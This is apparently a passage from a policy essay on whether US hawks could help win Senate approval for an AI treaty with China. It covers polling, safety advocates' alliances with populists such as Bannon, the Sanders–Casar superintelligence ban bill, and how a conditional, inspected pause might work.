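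Any concession offered to hawks for their support would also have to concern security. Kreps and colleagues note that a senator who traded his endorsement for a bridge or a tax break would look corrupt, and his endorsement would no longer reassure anyone. For AI, the obvious concessions are tighter export controls, stronger protection against spies at AI companies, and money for government testing. Moscow does not seem to have objected to the spending that Carter and Obama promised. Beijing might object more to tighter export controls, because it complains about them constantly and would want a deal to loosen them.

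The comparison between Bush's treaty and Obama's is the best evidence for the hawk's advantage because the terms were so similar. It is imperfect, since Russia invaded Georgia between the two votes and Republicans had grown keener to deny a Democratic president any victory. Kreps and colleagues admit that such partisanship is almost impossible to tell apart from sincere hawkishness. Democratic presidents have also won approval about as often as Republican ones overall, so the advantage mostly affects how much a president must concede to get it. It can still decide the outcome when nobody is willing to make those concessions. In 1999 the Senate rejected a treaty banning nuclear tests by 48 votes to 51, with 7% of Republicans in favour, which Bower (2008) describes as the worst foreign policy defeat of Clinton's presidency.

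The treaty with Russia that Bush got through the Senate so easily had no inspections of its own and relied on those of an older agreement that was due to expire. John Kerry, then a Democratic senator, called it "as flimsy a treaty as the United States Senate has ever considered". Senators approved it anyway, partly because they trusted a hawkish president and relations with Russia were good. Safety advocates might get an AI treaty through the Senate the same way, but without the inspections needed to detect a secret training run.

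A president who can't get the 67 Senate votes needed for a treaty could submit an AI agreement to both houses of Congress as an ordinary agreement, which needs only a majority in each. Nixon did this with part of his 1972 arms deal, which passed 88–2 in the Senate and 329–7 in the House. An AI agreement passed this way would have the backing of Congress, which a president's own promise lacks. It would still need votes from some hawks if the parties were evenly balanced.

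### Conservatives who want an agreement

Mark Beall was the Pentagon's first director of AI strategy and policy and now runs the AI Policy Network, an advocacy group. In June 2025 he told the House committee on competition with the Chinese Communist Party that America was in two races with China, and he wanted very different policies for each. He said America should win the commercial race through tighter security, faster adoption and deregulation. The race to superintelligence "cannot be won – only survived", he said, and he compared it to the Cuban missile crisis, after which the superpowers stepped back from nuclear war.

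Beall wanted to tell Beijing that America would outcompete it commercially and militarily, but he was open to "a narrow bilateral dialogue" on superintelligence and thought the two countries might need a treaty. "If we can implement appropriate verification measures, then maybe there could be a deal," he told the committee. The hedging was sensible for that audience, but it also shows that he was far from proposing terms.

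He had become more specific by the time of Trump's visit to Beijing in May 2026. In Townhall's *Trump Has the Cards for an AI Deal With China*, he said he had gone to China as a sceptic of broad cooperation and had met advisers to the Party, heads of AI laboratories and security strategists there. He proposed a "competition floor", above which the United States would compete without restraint and tighten export controls, while the two governments would work together below it to address the dangers of people using AI as a weapon and of AI escaping control. He asked the presidents for one sentence acknowledging the shared risk and an official on each side to follow it up, and by September the two presidents had agreed to more than that.

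Beall's plan gives hawks something they want up front, because it tightens export controls whether or not the talks succeed. That makes it easier to win support in Washington, but it also gives Beijing less reason to agree to anything demanding, as his own account suggests. The people he met raised export controls first, then limits on renting computing power, and only then the idea of managing risk together. One of them replied, "That did not end well for the Soviet Union," when he mentioned that Washington and Moscow had taken more than a decade to build nuclear coordination after the Cuban crisis.

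The Washington Examiner's *Tech insiders are building bunkers*, an opinion article published ahead of Xi's September visit, made the boldest appeal to Trump in a conservative newspaper. It urged him to "secure a strong international agreement" to end a reckless competition in which humans could lose control of AI, and flattered him as the man who wrote the book on making deals. Such an agreement would go well beyond the one-sentence statement and two designated officials that Beall had asked for. The article doesn't necessarily reflect the newspaper's own view, and the Examiner had attacked Sanders in May over a similar idea. In October it published *America couldn't govern AI if it wanted to*, in which Laffin (2026) argued that regulating AI requires a shared morality that Americans have lost, and that the realistic course was to beat China and pray that the catastrophes are small.

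Other writers think Trump himself could make a deal acceptable. RealClearWire's *The Summit Trump Should Schedule After Beijing* (2026) called for limits on military AI, which it described as "SALT for the algorithm age". It argued that Trump had lost some leverage over China but still had the credibility to propose rules that bound both countries equally. Brundage and Werner's *America First Meets Safety First* (2025) presented an AI deal with China as a chance for Trump to keep his promise to be a peacemaker. These writers were trying to persuade a hawk to negotiate, so their articles aren't evidence that hawks were ready to.

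The America First Policy Institute provides better evidence that a hawkish president can win over other hawks. In April its AI director, Yusuf Mahmood, described Chinese theft to Congress at length but did not propose talks. After the Beijing summit, the institute's *President Trump’s AI Leadership is winning support* said Trump was "absolutely correct to bring China to the table" and suggested that he might deserve the Nobel Peace Prize. The institute probably would not have written this about Joe Biden, so much of its enthusiasm may be loyalty to Trump. The paper also described the purpose of the agreements as stopping dangerous AI development "abroad", and the institute has not yet accepted limits on American AI.

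### What voters say about slowing down and falling behind

Pollsters have mostly asked Americans to choose between safety and staying ahead of China. A Fox News survey reported in *Voters say go slow on AI development* (Balara, 2025) offered that choice, as did Change Research's *Voters Prioritize AI Safety (Even If It Means Falling Behind China)* (2026). *China Fears Drive Polarization On AI Regulations* (Goddard, 2026) summarised a Politico poll from September that set the risk of human extinction against the risk of losing the lead. Researchers at the University of Maryland asked about a treaty, but it concerned weapons that can kill without human control.

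| Poll | What respondents considered | Result | Differences by party |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fox News, December 2025 (Balara) | Careful development to manage risks, or rapid advancement to stay ahead of countries like China | About 80% careful, 20% rapid | Majorities of all groups chose care |
| Change Research, April 2026 | Stricter rules, even if China might take the lead | A majority chose stricter rules | Republicans more opposed to regulation |
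| Politico, September 2026 (Goddard) | Whether slowing down and possibly falling behind is acceptable to reduce the risk that AI destroys humanity | Opinion split | Trump voters especially keen to keep the lead |
| University of Maryland | A treaty banning lethal autonomous weapons, with an international agency to enforce it | 74% in favour | Republicans 75%, Democrats 77% |

The wording clearly matters, because slowing down seems to be popular only when the question doesn't mention falling behind. The Fox News question paired "careful" with managing risks to the United States, which few people would oppose, and didn't mention that being careful might mean losing America's lead. Politico's question did, and the large majority disappeared. In the same month, Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) found 86% in favour of making AI companies meet independent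 safety standards "even if it slows down AI development".

America's New Majority Project, a conservative polling group, found the same effect in an older survey. In that survey, 66% of Americans favoured limiting rapid AI development, including 66% of Republicans and 64% of Democrats. Support weakened when respondents considered that China might become the world leader in AI, but those who wanted rapid development remained a minority. A poll that TIME reported before the 2024 election had also found majorities of both parties sceptical of racing China without rules at home.

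Republican voters probably care more about China than about avoiding regulation. In Politico's *Poll* (2026), published in May, only 13% of Trump's voters thought the government should leave AI to the market. By September, his voters stood out for wanting to keep the lead over other countries. An agreement that slowed China too would directly address the worry about losing that lead, but none of the questions in the table that mention China describes one. Those questions are about whether America should slow down while China, presumably, carries on. Support for a limit that inspectors could check in both countries might be considerably higher than the Politico poll suggests.

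The University of Maryland survey offers some support for this guess. Its respondents first heard arguments on both sides, including the warning that enemies might use such weapons while America and its allies had none. Republicans still supported the treaty about as strongly as Democrats did. But overall support had fallen from 81% in 2024. People may feel differently about banning killer robots than about limiting a technology that could make their country richer, and the question didn't single out China, which many Republicans trust less than other countries.

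The public also cares less about competing with China than politicians tend to assume. In October, *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026) reported an AP-NORC poll in which about eight in ten adults called it extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control. Slightly fewer than half said the same of competing with China.

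Many Americans don't believe the United States is ahead of China in AI. In a June survey by the Pew Research Center (2026), only 17% of Republicans and 9% of Democrats said the United States was more advanced, and in each party more people said China was. Security specialists generally think the United States leads. A promise to negotiate from strength will not impress voters who believe China is winning, although they might welcome an agreement that stopped China from pulling further ahead.

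Polls like these are a weak guide to what senators would do. Before the New START vote, a majority of Americans supported the treaty, but 83% had heard little or nothing about it, so senators could oppose it without much fear of their voters. An AI treaty would get more attention because people already worry about AI, which could make the treaty easier to pass or easier to attack.

### When a hawk's support would not help

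Many of the coalition's nationalists are hawks about China but doves about AI, in Kreps and colleagues' sense of the word. They would restrain American companies even if China didn't reciprocate. Marjorie Taylor Greene's objections to AI, and many of Josh Hawley's, would justify that unilateral restraint. If Hawley endorsed a treaty, a wary colleague could reasonably wonder whether he trusted the inspections or simply wanted to rein in Silicon Valley.

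An endorsement would mean more from a hawk who wants American AI to advance quickly and would regret slowing it without a benefit. Jim Banks, the Indiana senator behind several of the chip bills, is closer to this type. He sits on the Armed Services Committee, where he can see classified assessments of China, and he is not known as an opponent of the AI industry. He has shown some interest in safety measures that the United States could adopt alone, but has not endorsed a limit negotiated with Beijing. Winning over one senator like him could help safety advocates who want a treaty more than another hundred signatures from populist broadcasters would.

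The signalling argument depends on the hawk knowing something that his audience doesn't. Steve Bannon is outside government and receives no intelligence briefings, so senators would learn nothing about China if he vouched for its compliance. He could still help by reassuring Republican voters. A senator who fears a primary challenge might find it safer to vote for a treaty that Bannon supports on *War Room*.

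So far none of the best-known populists has endorsed a deal with China, and until one does, their hawkish reputations can't make a deal more acceptable. Nixon had acted, so his rivals on the right had to respond. Bannon signed the October 2025 statement, but his signature can't reassure a senator who distrusts Beijing because the statement does not mention China.

A hawkish ally who opposed the treaty could do more damage than an ordinary opponent. Senators would expect David Sacks to reject a limit on AI, so they would learn little from his opposition. If Bannon, who thinks superintelligence must be stopped, said that a particular agreement would let China cheat, people who share his fear of superintelligence would have more reason to believe him. Safety advocates are building up Bannon's authority on AI, which he could later use against their treaty.

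Trump is the only hawk who can sign an agreement, but his record on China is mixed. He talks constantly about beating China but has also approved chip sales, praised Xi and sought trade deals, so some voters may think he simply likes deals. His scorn for AI safety could help him more than his hawkishness. He has called the danger of human extinction a "HOAX", so if he accepted a limit to prevent it, people might conclude that he had learned something alarming. Ortutay and Sanders report that 67% of adults disapprove of how he has handled AI, so he might not persuade the country. But he would mainly need to persuade Republican senators, who rarely defy him.

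Democrats would have to supply many of the other votes. When Nixon's aides worried about a revolt on the right over his Soviet arms deal, Alexander Haig, then deputy to the national security adviser, wrote that these conservatives "have nowhere else to go". Nixon could risk angering them because most Democrats wanted arms control. Reagan was in the same position, and 98% of the Democrats who voted on the INF Treaty supported it. Democrats today might be less willing to give Trump a victory, particularly if he had won China's agreement by offering advanced chips, which several Democrats have fought to keep from Beijing.

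A hawk who had the votes for a deal could also lose them if approval took too long. Carter lost SALT II because the Soviet Union invaded Afghanistan six months after he signed it, before the Senate had voted. Negotiating the details of AI inspections and getting them through the Senate could take considerably longer than six months, and a clash over Taiwan in the meantime might make Republicans unwilling to approve any agreement with China, even one Trump had signed.

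## How safety advocates handle the disagreement over China

A safety organisation that wants a treaty with China has to decide how much to say about the treaty to allies who regard Beijing as the enemy. It can keep quiet about China, work with them only on American law, present a treaty as a restraint on Beijing, support both chip controls and talks, or refuse to work with these allies. Some advocates do several of these at once. Max Tegmark appeared on Steve Bannon's podcast the same day he joined two Chinese scientists on Bernie Sanders's panel at the Capitol.

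### Leaving China out

The Future of Life Institute left China out of both of the coalition's founding documents, which gained it signatures from people who could never have agreed on a treaty. But the omission also lets anyone cite the documents in support of their own policy. Sanders quoted the institute's October 2025 demand for a prohibition on superintelligence in the findings of his March bill to freeze data-centre construction, the *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act* (2026). Some signatories may have wanted a prohibition only if China joined it, but Sanders used the demand to support a freeze on American construction alone.

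Allies can also agree on an American law and postpone their disagreement over China. The Decoder's *MAGA-aligned groups want government oversight of frontier AI models* describes a letter in which Humans First and other conservative groups asked Trump to require safety tests before companies release their most advanced models. The signers included Bannon, Jason Van Beek of the Future of Life Institute, and Brendan Steinhauser of the Alliance for Secure AI. Josh Hawley's bill for compulsory testing has at least two Republican supporters, since LegisLetter's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* lists a cosponsor from Tennessee and both of that state's senators are Republicans.

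Even if this approach wins a national rule, the rule will eventually need an international counterpart to be effective. Robert Wright points out in NonZero's *AI and the New McCarthyism* that if the United States taxes or freezes data centres, companies can build them abroad. He compares this to the 15% minimum tax on multinational companies, which 136 countries accepted before it failed in the United States, mostly because of Republican opposition. Hostility to China is a further obstacle among populists such as Bannon, who sometimes goes to commercial breaks with a song called "Take Down the CCP". Wright hopes that alarm about AI might make populists more open to an international agreement, but calls this "a pretty wild dream".

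### Bringing China in

Steinhauser, who works mainly with conservatives, has presented a deal with China as something a tough president should want. On 2 September he called for Trump and Xi to reach an "enforceable, verifiable" agreement on AI, according to Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026). Ro Khanna, the senior Democrat on the House committee on competition with the Chinese Communist Party, asked for one on "basic inspections and safety standards". Hawks can see either proposal as a way to get inspectors into Chinese data centres, and Mark Beall's plan for limited talks appeals to hawks in a similar way.

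This gives hawks a reason of their own to support a limit. But if an organisation mentions only the inspectors going to China, its allies will feel cheated when they learn that Chinese inspectors would come to Texas. Chinese officials can read the same articles, and some people in China already suspect that American proposals are a trap. It would be safer to admit at the start that both countries would be inspected, even if some hawks then lose interest.

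Supporting chip controls alongside talks gives safety advocates more in common with Bannon and Hawley. Sanders also supports both, though few people think of him as a hawk. His data-centre bill would ban exports of chips for large-scale AI to any country without laws comparable to those it requires of the United States. China could therefore get chips by changing its laws, which a flat ban would not allow. But the laws would have to cover safety reviews, electricity bills, union jobs and the sharing of AI's profits, so the ban would probably cut off Britain and Japan too. The condition also depends on a country's laws rather than on what its data centres do, so Beijing could pass the laws and ignore them. A safety organisation would do better to make inspections the condition.

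The other danger is that hawks accept safety advocates' help in winning chip controls and then oppose talks with China. Senator Jon Kyl won concessions from Barack Obama over New START and then opposed the treaty, and nothing obliges Bannon or Hawley to support an AI treaty in return for the advocates' help.

### Refusing the alliance

No prominent safety organisation seems to have publicly refused to work with Bannon because of his views on China. In the nearest example, which did not concern China, the Center for AI Safety parted with John Sherman, its director of public engagement, a little over two weeks after hiring him. Clips had surfaced in which he said that the "proper reaction" to the AI race was to burn down the laboratories, according to Transformer's *The AI safety movement needs normies*. Sherman said he regretted the words. The episode shows that an organisation can drop an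 ally quickly, but dropping one who brings Republican votes would be harder.

Refusing to work with Bannon would spare an organisation from defending him to Democrats, or to Chinese scientists it hopes to work with. But it would also have meant giving up an influential ally in the July 2025 fight over the proposed moratorium on state AI laws. Anton Leicht, in *Don't Build An AI Safety Movement*, credits the moratorium's defeat to popular opposition, whose most visible representatives were Bannon and Senator Marsha Blackburn. He adds that PauseAI's contribution "paled dramatically" beside Bannon's.

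Leicht, who writes about AI policy, would prefer small organisations that each speak for one group on one issue. He praises Encode, a youth organisation that has made progress on legislation against child sexual abuse material. A group like that could work with Hawley for years without discussing China. But it could not do much for a treaty, because its supporters joined for another reason.

### The Sanders–Casar bill

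On 23 September, the day before Xi's meeting with Trump at the White House, Sanders and Greg Casar released the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act. It would ban superintelligence permanently and pause advanced AI until a new Department of Artificial Intelligence had written safety rules. Individuals who broke the law could face up to 20 years in prison, as in Hawley's bill on AI trade with China.

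According to Sanders and Casar's one-page summary, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, the bill would make it American policy to pursue "international agreements, allied coordination, and policies such as export controls" to prevent superintelligence anywhere in the world. Roll Call reports that the new department would work with the State Department on the agreements. The government would have to try, but the summary includes no deadline or plan for inspections. The pause would end when the American rules were ready, whether or not China had slowed down, and the ban would continue even if China built a superintelligence.

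Casar acknowledged that some people, including some in the technology industry, object to a compulsory American pause without an international agreement. He replied that letting companies make voluntary commitments based on their own tolerance for risk "is not how this works in any other industry". That is a reasonable defence of compulsory rules, but it doesn't answer people who would accept them if China had them too.

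The definition of superintelligence strengthens the objection. Sanders and Casar include systems that "match or exceed" human abilities across a broad range of tasks, so the ban could apply to AI that is only as capable as a person. On 3 September, the day they announced their plan, OpenAI released its Astra model. Axios reported that the company's president, Greg Brockman, said it might be powerful enough to count as AGI. If he was right, the ban might cover a product that Americans already use. The new department would also supervise "the destruction of artificial superintelligence", so a hawk could fairly ask whether America would have to destroy its best models while China kept ones that were a few months behind. If Sanders and Casar meant something narrower, they would need to say so.

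No Republican seems to have sponsored or endorsed the bill. The Associated Press considered it unlikely to pass the Republican-controlled Congress, in a report Fortune published as *‘It doesn’t take a genius to say, 'slow it down''* (2026). The supporters named in the report were employees of AI companies, including a safety researcher at OpenAI. Bannon had spoken at the same event as Sanders eight days before the release, but he does not appear to have backed the bill either. Republicans have been more willing to sponsor weaker measures. According to Common Dreams, Mike Lawler, a New York Republican, co-sponsored a bill for voluntary guidelines on AI agents and introduced it on the day Sanders and Casar announced theirs.

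Steinhauser said Sanders and Casar deserved credit, but he wanted "a more measured approach" and did not endorse the ban. Three weeks earlier he had asked for a deal with Xi, which most people would expect conservatives to find harder to accept. He did not explain his objection in detail, and it may have been to the ban's breadth or to the new department. Still, Steinhauser, who has conservative allies, found it easier to support a limit that binds China than one that binds only America.

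The bill will expire when this Congress ends in early January. If Sanders and Casar reintroduce it, they could narrow the definition and say what would happen to the American pause if China ignored it.

### Whether a movement can change direction

Leicht doubts that safety organisations could steer a popular movement through a problem like this. In September 2025 he argued that supporters commit to particular demands and see any change to them as betrayal, while good AI policy must keep changing with the technology. If campaigners had built a movement around pausing at the level of GPT-4, an OpenAI model from 2023, its main demand would already have been unworkable. He also expected other causes to take over the movement, because nobody can see extinction risk falling, whereas anger at large companies is easy to sustain.

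A treaty with China would severely test such a movement. Negotiators might have to offer chips in exchange for inspections or accept a weaker limit than they wanted. People who joined to fight both Silicon Valley and the Chinese Communist Party might see either concession as surrender.

Alex McCoy, who runs the left-wing side of Humans First's coalition, told Transformer that this attitude was typical of the safety community's "anti-politics". He said Congress will do something about AI anyway, and the constituencies that organise will shape what it does. Sherman made a similar point about the public, arguing that advocates have to take "side roads" through people's worries about their children or a nearby data centre. Extinction came last among the public's concerns about AI in a 2025 poll that Transformer cites, so advocates may need to link it to other concerns to get it onto the agenda.

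Some populist movements also change their demands without breaking up. Much of the coalition that took Britain out of the European Union later regrouped around migration. But its leaders chose the new demand. In the coalition against superintelligence, Bannon probably has more influence over populist voters than any safety organisation. So far the evidence for Leicht's prediction is mixed. Only one principle in the Pro-Human Declaration calls for an end to the race to superintelligence, which looks like the drift he feared. Yet Sanders and Casar made a ban on superintelligence the first provision of their bill.

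Leicht also criticizes advocates who change their language to please whoever is in power. In *The Real Sycophancy Problem* (May 2025), he observed that most AI policy proposals now included a passage about beating China or securing American leadership. He thought Republican officials would see through this and Democrats would remember it. Such language could also help justify bad policy. When the Trump administration scrapped a Biden-era rule on chip exports, opening the way for large sales to the Middle East, it used the same language about winning the AI race that AI policy groups had used for months. Leicht warned against exaggerating the groups' influence, and the administration would probably have found another justification without them.

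He also listed "less adversarial US-China treaties" among the ideas that did not fit the administration's goals. That was more convincing in May 2025, before Trump agreed to a permanent AI dialogue with Xi, though a dialogue is far less than a treaty. Advocates could also reply that they have no time to wait for a friendlier government. Leicht considered this and thought rapid AI self-improvement too unlikely to justify the gamble. But AI now does a growing share of the research at leading companies, which makes the reply stronger than it was.

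*AI Safety Can’t Afford a Second Cause* suggests a more practical rule. The movement cannot avoid the politics of treaties with rivals and limits on computing power, because it exists to achieve them. Opinions on immigration or the Middle East only make it less credible to people who disagree. Under that rule, an advocate could campaign with Bannon for chip controls and ignore the rest of his programme, but could not keep quiet about the treaty indefinitely.

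After the National Conservatism speeches of September 2025, advocates debated on an online forum whether allies need to agree on anything beyond stopping AI. Some would work with anyone who wanted to stop it, whatever the reason. Others replied that nationalists, some of whom want to leave the United Nations, were unlikely to support joint control of computing power with China. They argued that the alliance would therefore suit only people who want a national ban and expect every other country to adopt one without coordination. One participant doubted that the nationalists' interest would last and suspected that some would lose it if chatbots started favoring their side in the culture war.

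*AI safety needs a different kind of movement* defends coalitions whose members' reasons only partly overlap. Such a coalition is enough to pass an American law, because courts will enforce the law whatever its supporters' reasons were. But a treaty needs its supporters to keep backing it when China stalls or an inspector reports something suspicious, and their different reasons would matter then.

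Advocates' own wording can make a treaty harder to defend. In August 2023 a newsletter from the Center for AI Safety said that "China" had tried to keep its access to chips by smuggling them, buying chips just under the legal limit and investing in chipmaking. A safety researcher objected that the sentence treated many companies and officials as a single actor with a plan. He thought this encouraged readers to see a conflict between nations, when the companies were mostly competing with others in their own country.

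An advocate can say that MiniMax, rather than China, copied an American model without weakening the case for better security, and doing so makes it easier to explain later why the Chinese government might be worth talking to. Still, country names are ordinary shorthand, and the Chinese government really was investing in chipmaking. The researcher's view that governments were not yet important players in AI was also easier to defend in 2023 than it is today, when Washington and Beijing both help decide who gets chips.

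### A pause that China does not follow

Suppose Congress bans training runs larger than any that American companies have completed, and the law does not mention other countries. Six months later, American intelligence agencies report that Chinese companies have started runs above that limit. If China was seven months behind at the start and kept its usual pace, it is one month behind. If it slowed to half that pace because it had no new American models to copy, it is four months behind.

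The coalition's members would have to decide what to ask for next. None has published a plan for this situation, so the answers in the table are inferences from what they have said about AI and China.

| Partner | Keep the American pause? | Likely demand concerning China |
|---|---|---|
| Security hawks who had accepted the pause | No | Tighter chip controls |
| Bannon | Unclear | A complete quarantine |
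| Populists worried mainly about jobs and local communities | Yes | Little |
| Sanders | Yes | A treaty, with export controls as pressure |
| MIRI | Yes | A treaty with inspections |
| Advocates close to Anthropic | Perhaps not for long | A pause that binds both countries, and chip controls until then |

At first the coalition might look united, because nearly all its members could support tighter chip controls. But these would do little about training runs already under way on chips China had. After a few weeks the members would have to say whether American companies should start training again, and the tech right, which had opposed the pause, would be saying it had predicted this.

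Their answers would depend on what they fear. Someone who thinks nobody can control a superintelligence has no reason to resume development, since a second reckless developer would only add to the danger, but someone who thinks China might build one and control it has a strong reason to. People with either fear could sign the October 2025 statement. Bannon has expressed both fears, so his answer is hard to predict.

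The partners who kept the pause would then disagree about China. Sanders and MIRI would want to offer China something for stopping, most obviously chips, but Bannon wants no chips to go there. The safety advocates would be negotiating a deal that Bannon would probably attack, while needing his followers to defend an unpopular pause.

The coalition could avoid much of this disagreement by agreeing on the terms of a pause before it began. The most obvious term would make the pause conditional on verified Chinese restraint, so American companies would stop only once inspectors confirmed that Chinese companies had stopped too. Hawks could accept this more easily because it would rule out a one-sided pause. But it would give Beijing a veto over American safety measures, and populists who want to stop AI to protect American workers would get nothing while the two governments argued. To address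 the populists' concerns, the coalition could put testing and liability rules in a separate law that applied whatever China did.

A second possibility is for the United States to pause first, for a limited time. MIRI's draft treaty gives countries 120 days to register their large chip clusters. Congress could impose a pause for those four months and extend it only if China had registered its clusters and let inspectors check them. The United States would lose four months of a seven-month lead if China ignored the offer and kept its usual pace, or two months if China slowed by half. Many hawks would still think that too much. Beijing might also wait out the four months while its companies caught up. Four months would be long enough to begin counting chips, but far too short to develop the secure monitoring devices that a lasting limit needs.

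Someone would also have to decide whether China had complied. A president who made that decision alone could end an unwelcome pause on weak evidence, or overlook a violation to keep good relations with Xi. The partners would do better to agree in advance on what counts as a breach, such as an unregistered cluster above a certain size, and to ask for a published intelligence assessment. They would also need to agree on whether chip controls would loosen if China passed its inspections. Hawks might accept that for a limited number of chips at registered sites, but Bannon would have to give up his demand for a total ban.

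In the findings of his data-centre bill, Sanders noted that Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind would support a pause if he knew that other countries and companies had paused too, and that Dario Amodei would be "absolutely in favor of trying" to slow down if other countries did. Sanders cited both men in support of a freeze that did not depend on others doing the same.

A conditional pause is harder to rally a crowd around. A protest outside Anthropic's San Francisco office in March 2026 drew between a few dozen and a couple of hundred people, and Transformer argued that hedged demands, such as asking chief executives to pause if everyone else does, can attract only limited crowds. Even without a crowd, a safety organisation could ask Bannon, Hawley and its other allies to sign another one-sentence statement, saying that the United States should stop building superintelligence if inspectors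 can confirm that China has stopped, and should admit Chinese inspectors on the same terms. The statement would collect fewer signatures than the last one, but the organisation would learn in advance which allies it could count on.
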